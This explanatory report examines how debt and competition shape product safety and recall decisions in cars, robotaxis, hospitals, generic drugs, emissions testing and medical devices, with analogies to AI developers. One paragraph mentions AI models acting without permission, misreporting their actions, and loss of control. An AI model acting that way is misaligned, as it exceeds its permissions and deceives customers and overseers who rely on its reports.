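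Even the harmful results can't be attributed to debt alone, because a buyout brings new managers, a plan to sell within a few years and a drive to cut costs along with the loan. A buyer with no debt might have made the same staff cuts. Prior decline is an unlikely explanation for the harms, since buyers tend to choose financially healthy hospitals.

*Capital Structure & Firm Outcomes* (Bhardwaj, Gupta and Howell, 2025) separates the effects of debt from those of a change of owner by studying dividend recapitalisations, in which a company already owned by private equity borrows money and pays it to its investors. The company gets more debt but no new plant or owner. Owners tend to do these deals when credit is easy to obtain, so the researchers could compare companies whose debts rose for reasons unrelated to their own condition. Total debt rose by 84% on average, the chance of financial distress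 increased sharply, and employees' wages fell.

These results show that debt alone can put a sound company in financial danger and put pressure on its workers' pay. They don't measure safety, so harm to safety still has to be inferred. The hospital studies make that inference reasonable for work that depends on having enough staff at the bedside.

### The strength of the debt channel

| Study | Setting | Source of variation | Result | Main weakness |
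|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kini and colleagues | US firms in several industries | Industry cash-flow shocks; debt due when the crisis began | More recalls, and more severe ones, at indebted firms | Recalls are an indirect and delayed measure of defects |
| Allen | Firms' recalls and environmental violations | Long-term and short-term debt; matched firms | More recalls with long-term debt, fewer with short-term | Firms choose how long to borrow for |
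| Yang and colleagues | Chinese and US manufacturers | Strictness of debt enforcement | Debt goes with fewer failures in China, more in the US | Only two countries, which differ in many ways |
| Matsa | US supermarkets | Firms that took on high leverage | More missing items | Measures availability, not safety |
| Phillips and Sertsios | US airlines | Distress compared with bankruptcy | Service worse in distress, better in bankruptcy | Measures baggage and delays, not accidents |
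| Kannan and colleagues | 51 US hospitals | Purchase by private equity | Preventable harms up 25.4%; no clear change in 30-day deaths | Debt arrives together with new owners |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Companies that private equity owns | New loans taken out to pay investors | More distress, lower wages | No direct evidence on safety |

The evidence that debt can lower product quality is fairly strong, and it is strongest for firms that struggle to make their payments. Recalls were more common at firms with large debts due in the crisis, and airlines' service was better in bankruptcy than in the distress before it. In both cases, the trouble seems to come from payments due soon. The evidence is weaker for debt that a firm can comfortably afford. Kini and Yang and their colleagues do link leverage in general to recalls or product failures in the United States, but a minority of firms in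 trouble could account for much of that average link.

The evidence on safety is thinner and comes mainly from recalls, which are hard to interpret, and from hospitals, where debt is only one of several things that changed. Debt probably makes safety failures somewhat more likely at a firm that is short of cash and has no lender monitoring it closely, while its effect at other firms appears small or uncertain. Judging whether a particular firm is under this kind of pressure would require comparing its cash with the payments due over the next year or two.

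## Cars: plants run above capacity and recalls held back

A carmaker that can easily pay its debts may still run its factories too hard. Suppose a plant designed to make 200,000 cars a year has annual fixed costs of $400 million, including depreciation and interest. Each car brings in $3,000 more than its parts and labour cost, but cars made in overtime cost an extra $500 each. Utilisation is the plant's annual output divided by 200,000.

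| Utilisation | Cars made | Earnings before fixed costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160,000 | $480 million | $80 million |
| 100% | 200,000 | $600 million | $200 million |
| 110% | 220,000 | $650 million | $250 million |

Going from 100% to 110% of capacity raises output by a tenth and profit by a quarter. The plant's cost is sunk and doesn't affect the $50 million gain, so running above capacity doesn't by itself show pressure to recover capital. That pressure matters earlier, when the company decides how much spare capacity to build. A company that must earn its money back quickly may prefer overtime to a second plant that might stand half empty in the next slump. A university press release, *Overtime and adding options led to auto recalls costing $167 million* (2016), noted that US carmakers were meeting rising demand with overtime and extra shifts instead of new capacity.

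Tired workers assemble and inspect cars less carefully, and temporary workers may not know the job as well. People on a busy line also have less time to work out why a part doesn't fit. *Avoiding the Damage of Product Recalls*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the operations researcher Serguei Netessine, cites a 1993 case study of a plant that Toyota and General Motors (GM) ran together. Workers at the plant often forced badly designed connections into place to keep up with the line.

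### More recalls from busy plants

In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine (2017) matched assembly-line data with NHTSA's recall records. They studied cars that Chrysler, Ford, GM, Honda, Mazda, Mitsubishi and Toyota built in North America from 2000 to 2006. The sample covered 32 plants, 80 models and 232 car-model-years (each is one model in one year). The main results concern manufacturing recalls, which correct mistakes in assembly, such as a loose bolt.

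Production above 100% of capacity was associated with more than eight additional manufacturing recalls, at a cost of $167 million over the seven years. Adding four factory-installed options to a car was associated with two more recalls and $46.2 million in costs. With more options, workers switch between tasks more often, and hurried inspectors miss more of the workers' mistakes. Building several models on one line was associated with more recalls only when the plant was also busy.

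The counts are more reliable than the dollar figures. Those figures work out at just over $20 million per recall, but according to the press release they are based on an average of 10,000 cars per recall at $200 a car, which is only $2 million.

These results are associations, because carmakers chose which plants to run on overtime, usually the ones making popular cars. A popular model has more owners to complain about it, so its faults are more likely to be discovered. A plant may also be busiest just after a new model goes on sale, when workers are still learning to build it. The bias could also run the other way, if buyers prefer the most reliable brands and keep those plants full.

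Design recalls offer a rough check on whether assembly mistakes alone explain the extra recalls. A design fault exists before the plant builds its first car, so overtime can't create one. *The auto industry's growing recall problem* (2018), by the consultancy AlixPartners, explains that a fault in a car's systems usually affects every car of that model, while a manufacturing fault affects only cars from one plant during a short period. If overtime caused the extra recalls only through assembly mistakes, design recalls should not rise with utilisation.

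Netessine reports that each 5% increase in utilisation went with 9.8% more design recalls, compared with 13.6% more manufacturing recalls. He thinks that workers on a busy line have less time to notice design flaws. That is possible, but popular cars may simply attract more scrutiny of every kind. If scrutiny explains all of the 9.8%, it probably explains a similar amount of the 13.6%, which would leave less than a third of the association with manufacturing recalls for overtime to explain.

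Netessine also reports that recalls start to rise significantly once a plant passes 98% of capacity. If that is right, a little slack would prevent much of the harm. Overtime plausibly causes some defects, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If overtime causes defects by tiring people, an AI developer that runs its chips day and night has less to worry about than one that overworks the staff who test its models.

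### GM's ignition switch and Toyota's pedals

Recalls for design faults depend on how companies design cars and on what they do when they learn of a fault. A company has to pay for a recall right away, but it may pay nothing for years if it stays silent about the fault.

In 2014 GM began recalling about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's engineers had known for about a decade that the switch could slip, but they treated this as an inconvenience to drivers, and in 2005 the company turned down possible fixes partly because of their cost. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case and admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, about the defect.

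GM was losing billions of dollars in 2005 and went bankrupt in 2009, and its financial trouble may well have made a cheap switch harder to replace. But that doesn't explain why GM still said nothing about the switch in 2012 and 2013, when it had shed most of its debts and was making a profit. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said the company's outside investigators found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost.

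Toyota was one of the strongest companies in the industry when it faced a similar choice. Some of its accelerator pedals could stick, and others could catch on the floor mat. It recalled 9 million vehicles in 2009 and 2010, which may have cost it more than $1 billion, according to INSEAD Knowledge. In 2014 it agreed to pay another $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case and admitted misleading customers about both faults. In an earlier internal presentation, Toyota staff had counted more than $100 million saved by persuading NHTSA to accept a limited floor-mat recall in 2007.

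A company can therefore hold back a recall without being in financial distress, as long as it believes that it will probably get away with it or that the fault is too minor to matter.

### When silence pays

Geng and Shi (2024), in *Do multinationals discriminate?*, model this choice. Let C be the cost of a recall, including repairs and lost sales, and K the additional penalty for hiding the fault. Let q be the chance that the regulator or customers discover it. A firm that recalls the product pays C. A firm that stays silent pays C + K if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, so it should recall when

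q × (C + K) > C

If a recall costs $100 million and the penalty is $50 million, the firm gains by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above 67%. If the penalty is $300 million, the threshold falls to 25%. In the model, stricter monitoring and larger penalties always lead to more recalls.

Angrier customers don't always have the same effect. Suppose the penalty is $100 million and customers' anger doubles the cost of a recall from $100 million to $200 million. The threshold rises from 50% to 67%, so firms with a fair chance of escaping notice become more likely to hide the fault. Customers' anger encourages recalls only when discovery is almost certain.

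The model leaves out debt and the passage of time, but both are easy to add. If C and K are each $100 million and q is 60%, staying silent costs the firm $120 million on average, so it should choose the $100 million recall. But if the firm has only a 70% chance of surviving until someone discovers the fault, the expected cost of staying silent falls to $84 million, and waiting is cheaper than a recall.

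### Waiting for another company to go first

Firms that intend to announce a recall may still choose when to do so. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which one event temporarily makes others more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

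The first company in a cluster of recalls took a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the companies that followed. The advantage of following shrank with each day after the first recall, and the penalty for going first grew with the time since the last cluster. A manager who cares about the share price therefore has a reason to wait for a rival's announcement and then move quickly. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, a university news report on the study, says companies may do this consciously or unconsciously.

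Recalls could also cluster without any company waiting. Several carmakers may buy the same faulty part from one supplier, or one company's recall may prompt engineers elsewhere to check their own cars. The share-price results show companies have a motive to delay, but only internal records could show how often they act on it. The clusters also suggest delays of only weeks, far shorter than GM's.

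Publicity can counter the pressure to hold back recalls. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi studied 22 carmakers in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. When the media reported more on the safety of a company's cars, the company voluntarily recalled more of them. The effect appeared only for severe defects, and not for recalls that followed a government investigation. This suggests that managers have some discretion over voluntary recalls.

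### Missing recalls in China

Recalls that companies should have made but didn't are hard to count, so Geng and Shi compared car models sold in both China and the United States between 2004 and 2020. A company that recalls a model in only one of the two countries already knows about the fault.

When a company recalled a car model in the US, the chance that it would recall the same model in China within a year rose by only 12 to 13 percentage points. In Taiwan, where the law requires companies to repeat foreign recalls that apply to cars sold there, the figure was above 70%. A US recall raised the chance of a Chinese recall for a safety defect by 11.2 points and for a minor defect by 2.2 points, as one would expect if dangerous faults are harder to hide.

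Some of the missing recalls may have been unnecessary, because many of the Chinese cars came from local factories and may not have had the defects found in the US. But the figure was only about 15 points even for imported cars, so local production can't be the main explanation unless most of the imports came from plants that the US recalls didn't involve. The figure was 4 to 6 points lower for cars that foreign companies built in China with state-owned partners. Geng and Shi suspect that these partners' political connections protected them.

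China's penalties were also very small. The 2004 rules capped fines for recall violations at 30,000 yuan, less than the price of a car. In the model, K was close to zero, so a company gained by staying silent unless it was almost sure to be caught.

In 2012 the government published stricter rules that required companies to report their foreign recalls. After that, the chance that a US recall would lead to one in China rose from about 9% to 14%. This fits the model's prediction about regulation, but the timing fits less well, because the year-by-year increase became statistically significant only in 2015. The new rules also gave the regulator power to investigate customers' complaints, so the reporting requirement may not explain the whole increase. Even after the change, recalls in China remained far less common than one would expect from Taiwan's experience.

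### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo, which developed driverless taxis, had each received billions of dollars from investors when they had to decide how to respond to safety faults. GM bought Cruise in 2016 and had invested more than $10 billion in it by the end of 2024, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, Traffic Technology Today reports. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which doesn't publish Waymo's spending separately. Waymo announced raising $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, from Alphabet and outside investors.

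On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company had told the authorities, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next morning. Cruise's representatives planned to show a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that ended before its car hit the woman.

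The investigators blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not list financial pressure among the causes. The closest they came to describing a commercial motive was reporting that executives were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision, at a time when the company wanted to expand in the city. According to a timeline in the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the findings, safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet on the afternoon after the accident, but the chief executive and the chief operating officer refused. The timeline doesn't give their reasons.

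Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to deceive regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and didn't interview the regulators or assess whether the cars were safe. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The fine was trivial compared with GM's investment. Cruise suffered far more when California suspended its driverless permit three weeks after the accident. Cruise recalled the systems in 950 vehicles, replaced much of its leadership and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the business. If Cruise's executives kept quiet to protect the investment, they badly misjudged the risk of doing so.

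Waymo's overall safety record looks good. In September 2026, the company calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and cautions that the results depend on the method.

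A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, differences in reporting would have to be very large to explain a gap of this size.

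A self-driving car that is safe on average can still be dangerous in unusual conditions. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction zone. The department called such incidents "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but they had not solved the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, which the order did not require. In the same month it issued two safety recalls, one of them before it had a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

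Cruise refused to ground its fleet, while Waymo withdrew from more freeways than it had to, so heavy investment doesn't dictate how a company responds to a fault. But two cases are too few to show how much investment changes the odds, especially as the companies differed in much else. Cruise had to decide within a day of a horrific accident, whereas Waymo was responding to a regulator's order and had seen what happened to Cruise. Waymo's return to the freeways after May might also have been premature, but it is unknown whether the need for revenue hastened it.

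## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

When GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the time and money they still needed. Firms often face competition and the need to recover capital together, but they can face either one alone, as with a water company that owes its lenders billions but has no rivals, or a debt-free garage with six competitors on the same road.

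US supermarkets that borrowed heavily ran out of goods more often, but competition had the opposite effect. In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, Matsa (2011) used the same price-index records and found that shops facing more intense competition ran out less often. Competition from Walmart, which gave customers another place to shop, cut the number of missing items at large chains by about a third. Matsa told Kellogg Insight that cutting stock as deeply as Safeway did loses money in the long run even if fewer than one customer in 100,000 moves to another shop.

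Competition can also make it harder to recover capital, because it reduces the profits needed to repay a loan. In the earlier example of a firm that owed 60, a brand worth 20 was just enough to make the owners pay for safety tests. If a rival wiped out the brand's value, they would stop testing, while the owners of a firm with no debt would continue because they would still gain 1.6 from it. This effect is limited to indebted firms, but competition also works in other ways. It changed how public hospitals in England treated their patients, even though those hospitals had no shareholders to repay.

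### What buyers can see

Competition tends to improve quality that buyers can see and care about, but it can worsen quality that they can't see, or that they don't care about because other people bear the harm.

Suppose a firm can add a visible feature to its product, such as a better screen, or a hidden safeguard, such as a part that stops the battery catching fire. Each costs 3. The feature would attract customers worth 5 to the firm. Customers can't tell whether the safeguard is there, so it attracts none. Leaving lawsuits aside, the firm gains 2 from the feature and loses 3 on the safeguard.

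Now suppose an independent laboratory starts to publish safety ratings, and buyers care enough about fires that the safeguard would attract customers worth 6.

| | Cost | Extra revenue without a rating | Extra revenue with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden safeguard | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With the rating, a firm that has to choose between the feature and the safeguard picks the safeguard, and a firm that can afford both adds both. If buyers cared less and the safeguard brought in only 4, a firm that had to choose would still pick the feature. If the safeguard brought in less than 3, the rating wouldn't change what either firm does.

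The rating works only because customers can leave one firm for another, so a monopolist would have less reason to respond to it. It also does little if the fault harms people other than the customer. Even customers who understand the rating might choose a less safe product because it has a better screen.

In this example, the hidden safeguard neither helps nor hurts a firm against its competitors, but it becomes a disadvantage when firms compete on price. Suppose every firm already has the safeguard and makes a profit of 20, so its managers can afford to be cautious. If new rivals push that profit down to 2, a firm could drop the safeguard and either raise its profit to 5 or undercut the firms that keep theirs.

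Propper's *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS* summarises economic theory in which the effect of competition on quality depends on who sets prices. When a regulator fixes the price, firms can attract customers only by offering better quality, so competition should raise quality. When firms set their own prices, quality may go up or down.

### Two rounds of hospital competition in England

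England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced competition between hospitals twice, first when little information about quality of care was available and later when there was much more. From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors could choose which hospitals to buy treatment from. These buyers mostly wanted more treatment and shorter waits, and the public had no figures on each hospital's quality of care.

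Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that competition between hospitals shortened waiting times but raised the share of heart attack patients who died. They concluded that hospitals had improved waiting times, which buyers could see, by letting quality slip where nobody was measuring it.

The timing supports this. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. In an earlier version of the study, *Competition and Quality* (2003), the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the benefit of better medical technology. But heart attacks are emergencies, and few patients choose their hospital during one. The economists acknowledged that hospitals might have improved the treatments that patients can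 choose where to have, in which case overall quality could have risen.

In the 2000s the government tried hospital competition again, this time with fixed prices and far more published data. From 2006 patients had to be offered a choice of five hospitals. Propper reports that two studies found deaths after heart attacks then fell further in areas with more competition. One of them, by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, also found a larger fall in deaths from all causes, with no increase in spending. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* (2011), puts the benefit at 3,354 years of life, worth £227 million a year.

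Competition was associated with more heart attack deaths when quality was hidden and fewer when it was easier to see. This is some of the best evidence for the role of information, because the country, the type of hospital and the measure of quality were the same in both cases. It isn't conclusive, because fixed prices were introduced along with the data and could explain part of the change. The improvement in care for emergency patients is also odd, since they still had little choice of hospital. Propper suggests that hospitals with more rivals may have been better managed, which would help every patient.

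In *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, however, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) found that after the same reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. They think regulated prices are the likely cause. If the fixed price doesn't cover the cost of an operation, a hospital loses money on each patient and has no reason to compete for more. Competition therefore improves visible quality only where extra customers are profitable.

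### Generic drugs and the race to cut costs

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that other companies are now allowed to make. Its maker must show the FDA that the copy is equivalent to the original, but has much freedom in how to make it. For example, FDA rules require a company to train its workers but don't specify how. One factory may use skilled staff and good raw materials while another uses worn equipment and careless suppliers. The operations researcher George Ball (2025), in *Prescription for Trouble*, told a US Senate committee that virtually nobody in the supply chain can tell which drugs came from which kind of factory, so buyers choose on price.

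In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) studied 939 recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014. They found that more competition was associated with a higher number of severe manufacturing recalls and fewer minor ones. They measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs, which includes the generic versions of each original.

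The severe recalls were those in the FDA's Class I and Class II. The minor ones were in Class III, which includes small labelling mistakes, as Roddel (2018), in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk*, explains. In 2008 the drug company Actavis recalled its heart medicine Digitek after finding that pills contained twice the dose on the label, according to Hardy (2018), in *Cheaper Drugs at What Cost?*

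A manager has little choice about recalling pills with a double dose, but can often let a labelling mistake pass. Competition therefore seems to have made the drugs worse and made managers less willing to recall them when they had a choice. The fall in minor recalls also makes some innocent explanations less likely. If regulators had watched crowded markets more closely, or if competition had made firms more scrupulous, minor recalls should have gone up too.

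This association may not be causal, because drugs with many competing makers tend to be older and cheaper, and the companies that sell them may differ in other ways. The result also appears to conflict with the draft by Kini and colleagues, which linked concentrated industries to more recalls, but that draft combined industries whose buyers differ greatly in how well they can judge quality.

Ball and other colleagues later studied serious adverse events, meaning serious harm to patients who took a drug. Patients and doctors can report these themselves, so the numbers depend less on the manufacturer's willingness to admit a fault. According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, the researchers compared 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, mainly India, with 1,159 equivalent drugs from advanced economies and found 54% more unexpected serious adverse events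 in the first group. Generics that had been on the market for several years accounted for the entire difference.

Older generics usually have the thinnest profit margins, so we would expect this result if firms cut corners to lower costs. But the study compared countries, not numbers of rivals, and weaker inspections could also explain the result. The FDA has usually warned Indian factories weeks or months before a visit. When it arrived unannounced, the odds that a factory would get the worst possible inspection result rose by nearly 250%, according to Ball's testimony.

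Ball proposes putting a five-star quality rating on drug labels. In an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, he and his colleagues found that people preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. Buyers seem to care about drug quality once they can see it, at least when choosing on a screen.

A rating also has to be accurate. Ball wrote in The Conversation that the FDA's factory ratings helped predict recalls only when the inspector had never been to the factory before. After even one visit, inspectors had become too comfortable with the people they were inspecting.

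### Car owners who want a lenient inspector

Better information won't help if customers want the less safe product. The owner of a badly polluting car wants it to pass its emissions test, and most of the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which testing station the owner chooses.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations also repaired cars, and the repairs were worth far more to them than the tests. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year.

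On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. That is equivalent to passing about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival may have had about three times that effect.

A higher pass rate could just mean that cars in busy areas are in better condition, but several details suggest that stations were cheating to keep their customers:

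- Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a university or a police department. These stations had no customers to lose.
- Rivals had no measurable effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by wiping the car's stored error codes shortly before the test. The rules made this trick easier for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 than for newer ones. Rivals raised the pass rate of the older cars and made almost no difference to the newer ones.

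The response was strongest at stations that had opened within the past year. Each nearby rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 at established stations. Without nearby rivals, new stations were stricter than established ones. New stations had good reason to be desperate for customers, since 40% of them closed within a year and they could not attract customers by lowering prices.

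Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. This is a tiny share of 28 million tests, but the dirtiest 1% of cars produce about a fifth of all car emissions. Stations also had limited reason to fear the state, which inspected them all in 2010 and suspended or revoked only 175 licences.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't definitively prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. A Swedish study, *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022), makes a causal explanation more convincing. Habte and Holm examined 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015, using statistical methods designed to deal with this problem. They also found that stations with more competition were more lenient, even though Sweden had designed its market to discourage cheating.

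Inspectors who compete for the business of the people they inspect therefore need close supervision. So would the laboratory in the earlier example if manufacturers could choose who rated their products, because it would have a reason to give generous ratings. Something similar happened in finance. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn showing that corporate bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

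### Which AI faults customers would notice

Customers of an AI developer quickly notice wrong answers and outages, and a data leak harms them directly even if they find out about it late. They can switch to another developer, so competition should push companies to fix these faults. It is less clear whether competition discourages unauthorised behaviour, one of the problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A customer will be angry to discover that a model acted without permission, but may never discover it if the model misreports its actions. Misuse mostly harms outsiders, for example when a criminal uses a model to break into somebody else's network. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it, could harm customers too. But they can't judge that risk by using the product, and no single customer can reduce it much by switching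 to a safer one. Some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, because a filter that stops criminals will also block some harmless requests. Competition therefore gives developers a strong reason to make their models reliable, but much less reason to prevent misuse or loss of control unless they expect to pay for the harm.

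## Medical devices: launching before clinical testing

US law lets companies sell most medical devices without first testing them on patients. Like an AI developer, a device company can often decide how much testing to do before launch. The FDA keeps records of which products the company later recalled.

### Two routes to market

The amount of evidence the FDA asks for depends mainly on a device's risk. Very safe products, such as tongue depressors, usually need no review. Medium-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, normally need 510(k) clearance. The riskiest devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval.

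| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Usual evidence | Laboratory tests and technical descriptions | A clinical trial |
| Average time to a decision, first half of 2026 | 156 days | 599 days |
| Devices authorised in that half-year | 1,669 | 23 |

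An analysis by the investment bank BTIG, reported by MedTech Dive, found that premarket approval took about 15 months longer on average than 510(k) clearance, although a few very slow cases raised the average. In 2025 the gap was about eight months. A company seeking premarket approval also has to run a clinical trial before it can submit the results.

A month's delay in launching a device can forfeit a lot of profit. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) cites estimates that a new device costs $31 million to $94 million to bring to market and that gross margins often exceed 80%. BTIG's analyst noted that timing matters especially to small companies, which have to make their capital last until they can start selling.

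A device's risk largely determines its regulatory route, so a company can't simply pick the faster one. But a company that needs only 510(k) clearance can still choose to run a clinical study. If pressure to launch early affects testing, it should mainly affect that choice.

The comparison device may itself have reached the market through 510(k) clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence can therefore pass down a chain of similar products. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chain can include a device its maker has recalled.

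### More recalls on the stricter route

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, companies had recalled 27.1% of the devices with premarket approval and 10.7% of those with 510(k) clearance. After adjustment for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of devices with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the risk of a recall in the FDA's most serious category.

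Riskier devices have to take the stricter route, and their makers more often have to keep studying them after approval, which brings more faults to light. The comparison therefore can't show whether a clinical trial would make a particular device safer or less safe.

Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, often because they looked only at recalled devices. Most of those had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99% of all the devices Dubin and colleagues studied.

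The FDA's danger categories are also only a rough guide to harm. Dubin and colleagues note that a metal hip implant whose recall was in the middle category did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was in the top one.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A fairer test of clinical studies would compare devices that took the same regulatory route. Devices that use AI nearly allow this comparison, because 97.1% of those Windecker and colleagues reviewed had 510(k) clearance, some with a clinical study and some without. They range from programs that help radiologists read mammograms to scanners and a few implants with built-in AI.

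*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled medical devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused another 44. Of all the events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

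Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning a test on existing patient data or new patients. This was true of 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 77.7% of those from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public companies.

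Lee and colleagues then estimated the odds that a device had ever been recalled, taking account of its medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared it before 2020. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from public companies as for those from private companies, and 2.8 times as high for unvalidated devices as for validated ones. If a validated device from a private company had a 2% chance of recall, these odds ratios would imply about 11% for a validated device from a public company and about 5% for an unvalidated one from a private company. The estimate for public ownership is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 14.6.

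The researchers suggest that the link with public ownership "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches", and call for further study. Tinglong Dai, one of them, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the result surprised them because they had expected public companies to manage risk better.

### Other reasons for the gap between public and private companies

If investors caused recalls by pushing companies to skip clinical tests, the link between public ownership and recalls should have weakened once Lee and colleagues accounted for validation. After that adjustment, the odds ratio was 5.9. Investors could still have rushed the engineering or led companies to run smaller studies, but differences in whether companies reported a test can't alone explain the 5.9.

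The researchers' counting method inflates the 91.8% figure. They counted every pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so a faulty part in five similar scanners could produce five events. Some devices were also recalled repeatedly. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, another count of AI devices, found that a single device accounted for 10 of 113 recalls. A few large manufacturers with families of similar products could therefore account for much of the total. The odds ratio is less affected because it depends only on whether a device was ever recalled, but one shared fault can still affect several devices.

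A more serious problem is that the analysis did not adjust for units sold. Lee and colleagues' percentages imply that the average recall event at a public company covered about seven times as many units as one at a private company, and Dai himself called public companies "the big fish in this still-small pond", according to Optometry Times (2025). Wider use brings more complaints, which expose more faults. Suppose each unit in use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a certain fault in a given year. The manufacturer has about a 10% chance of learning of the fault that year if hospitals use 1,000 units, and about a 50% chance if they use 7,000.

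Recall rates also vary with the type of product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined hardware and software and 2.1% for software alone. Large public companies probably make more of the devices with hardware, such as scanners, while start-ups can more easily sell software alone.

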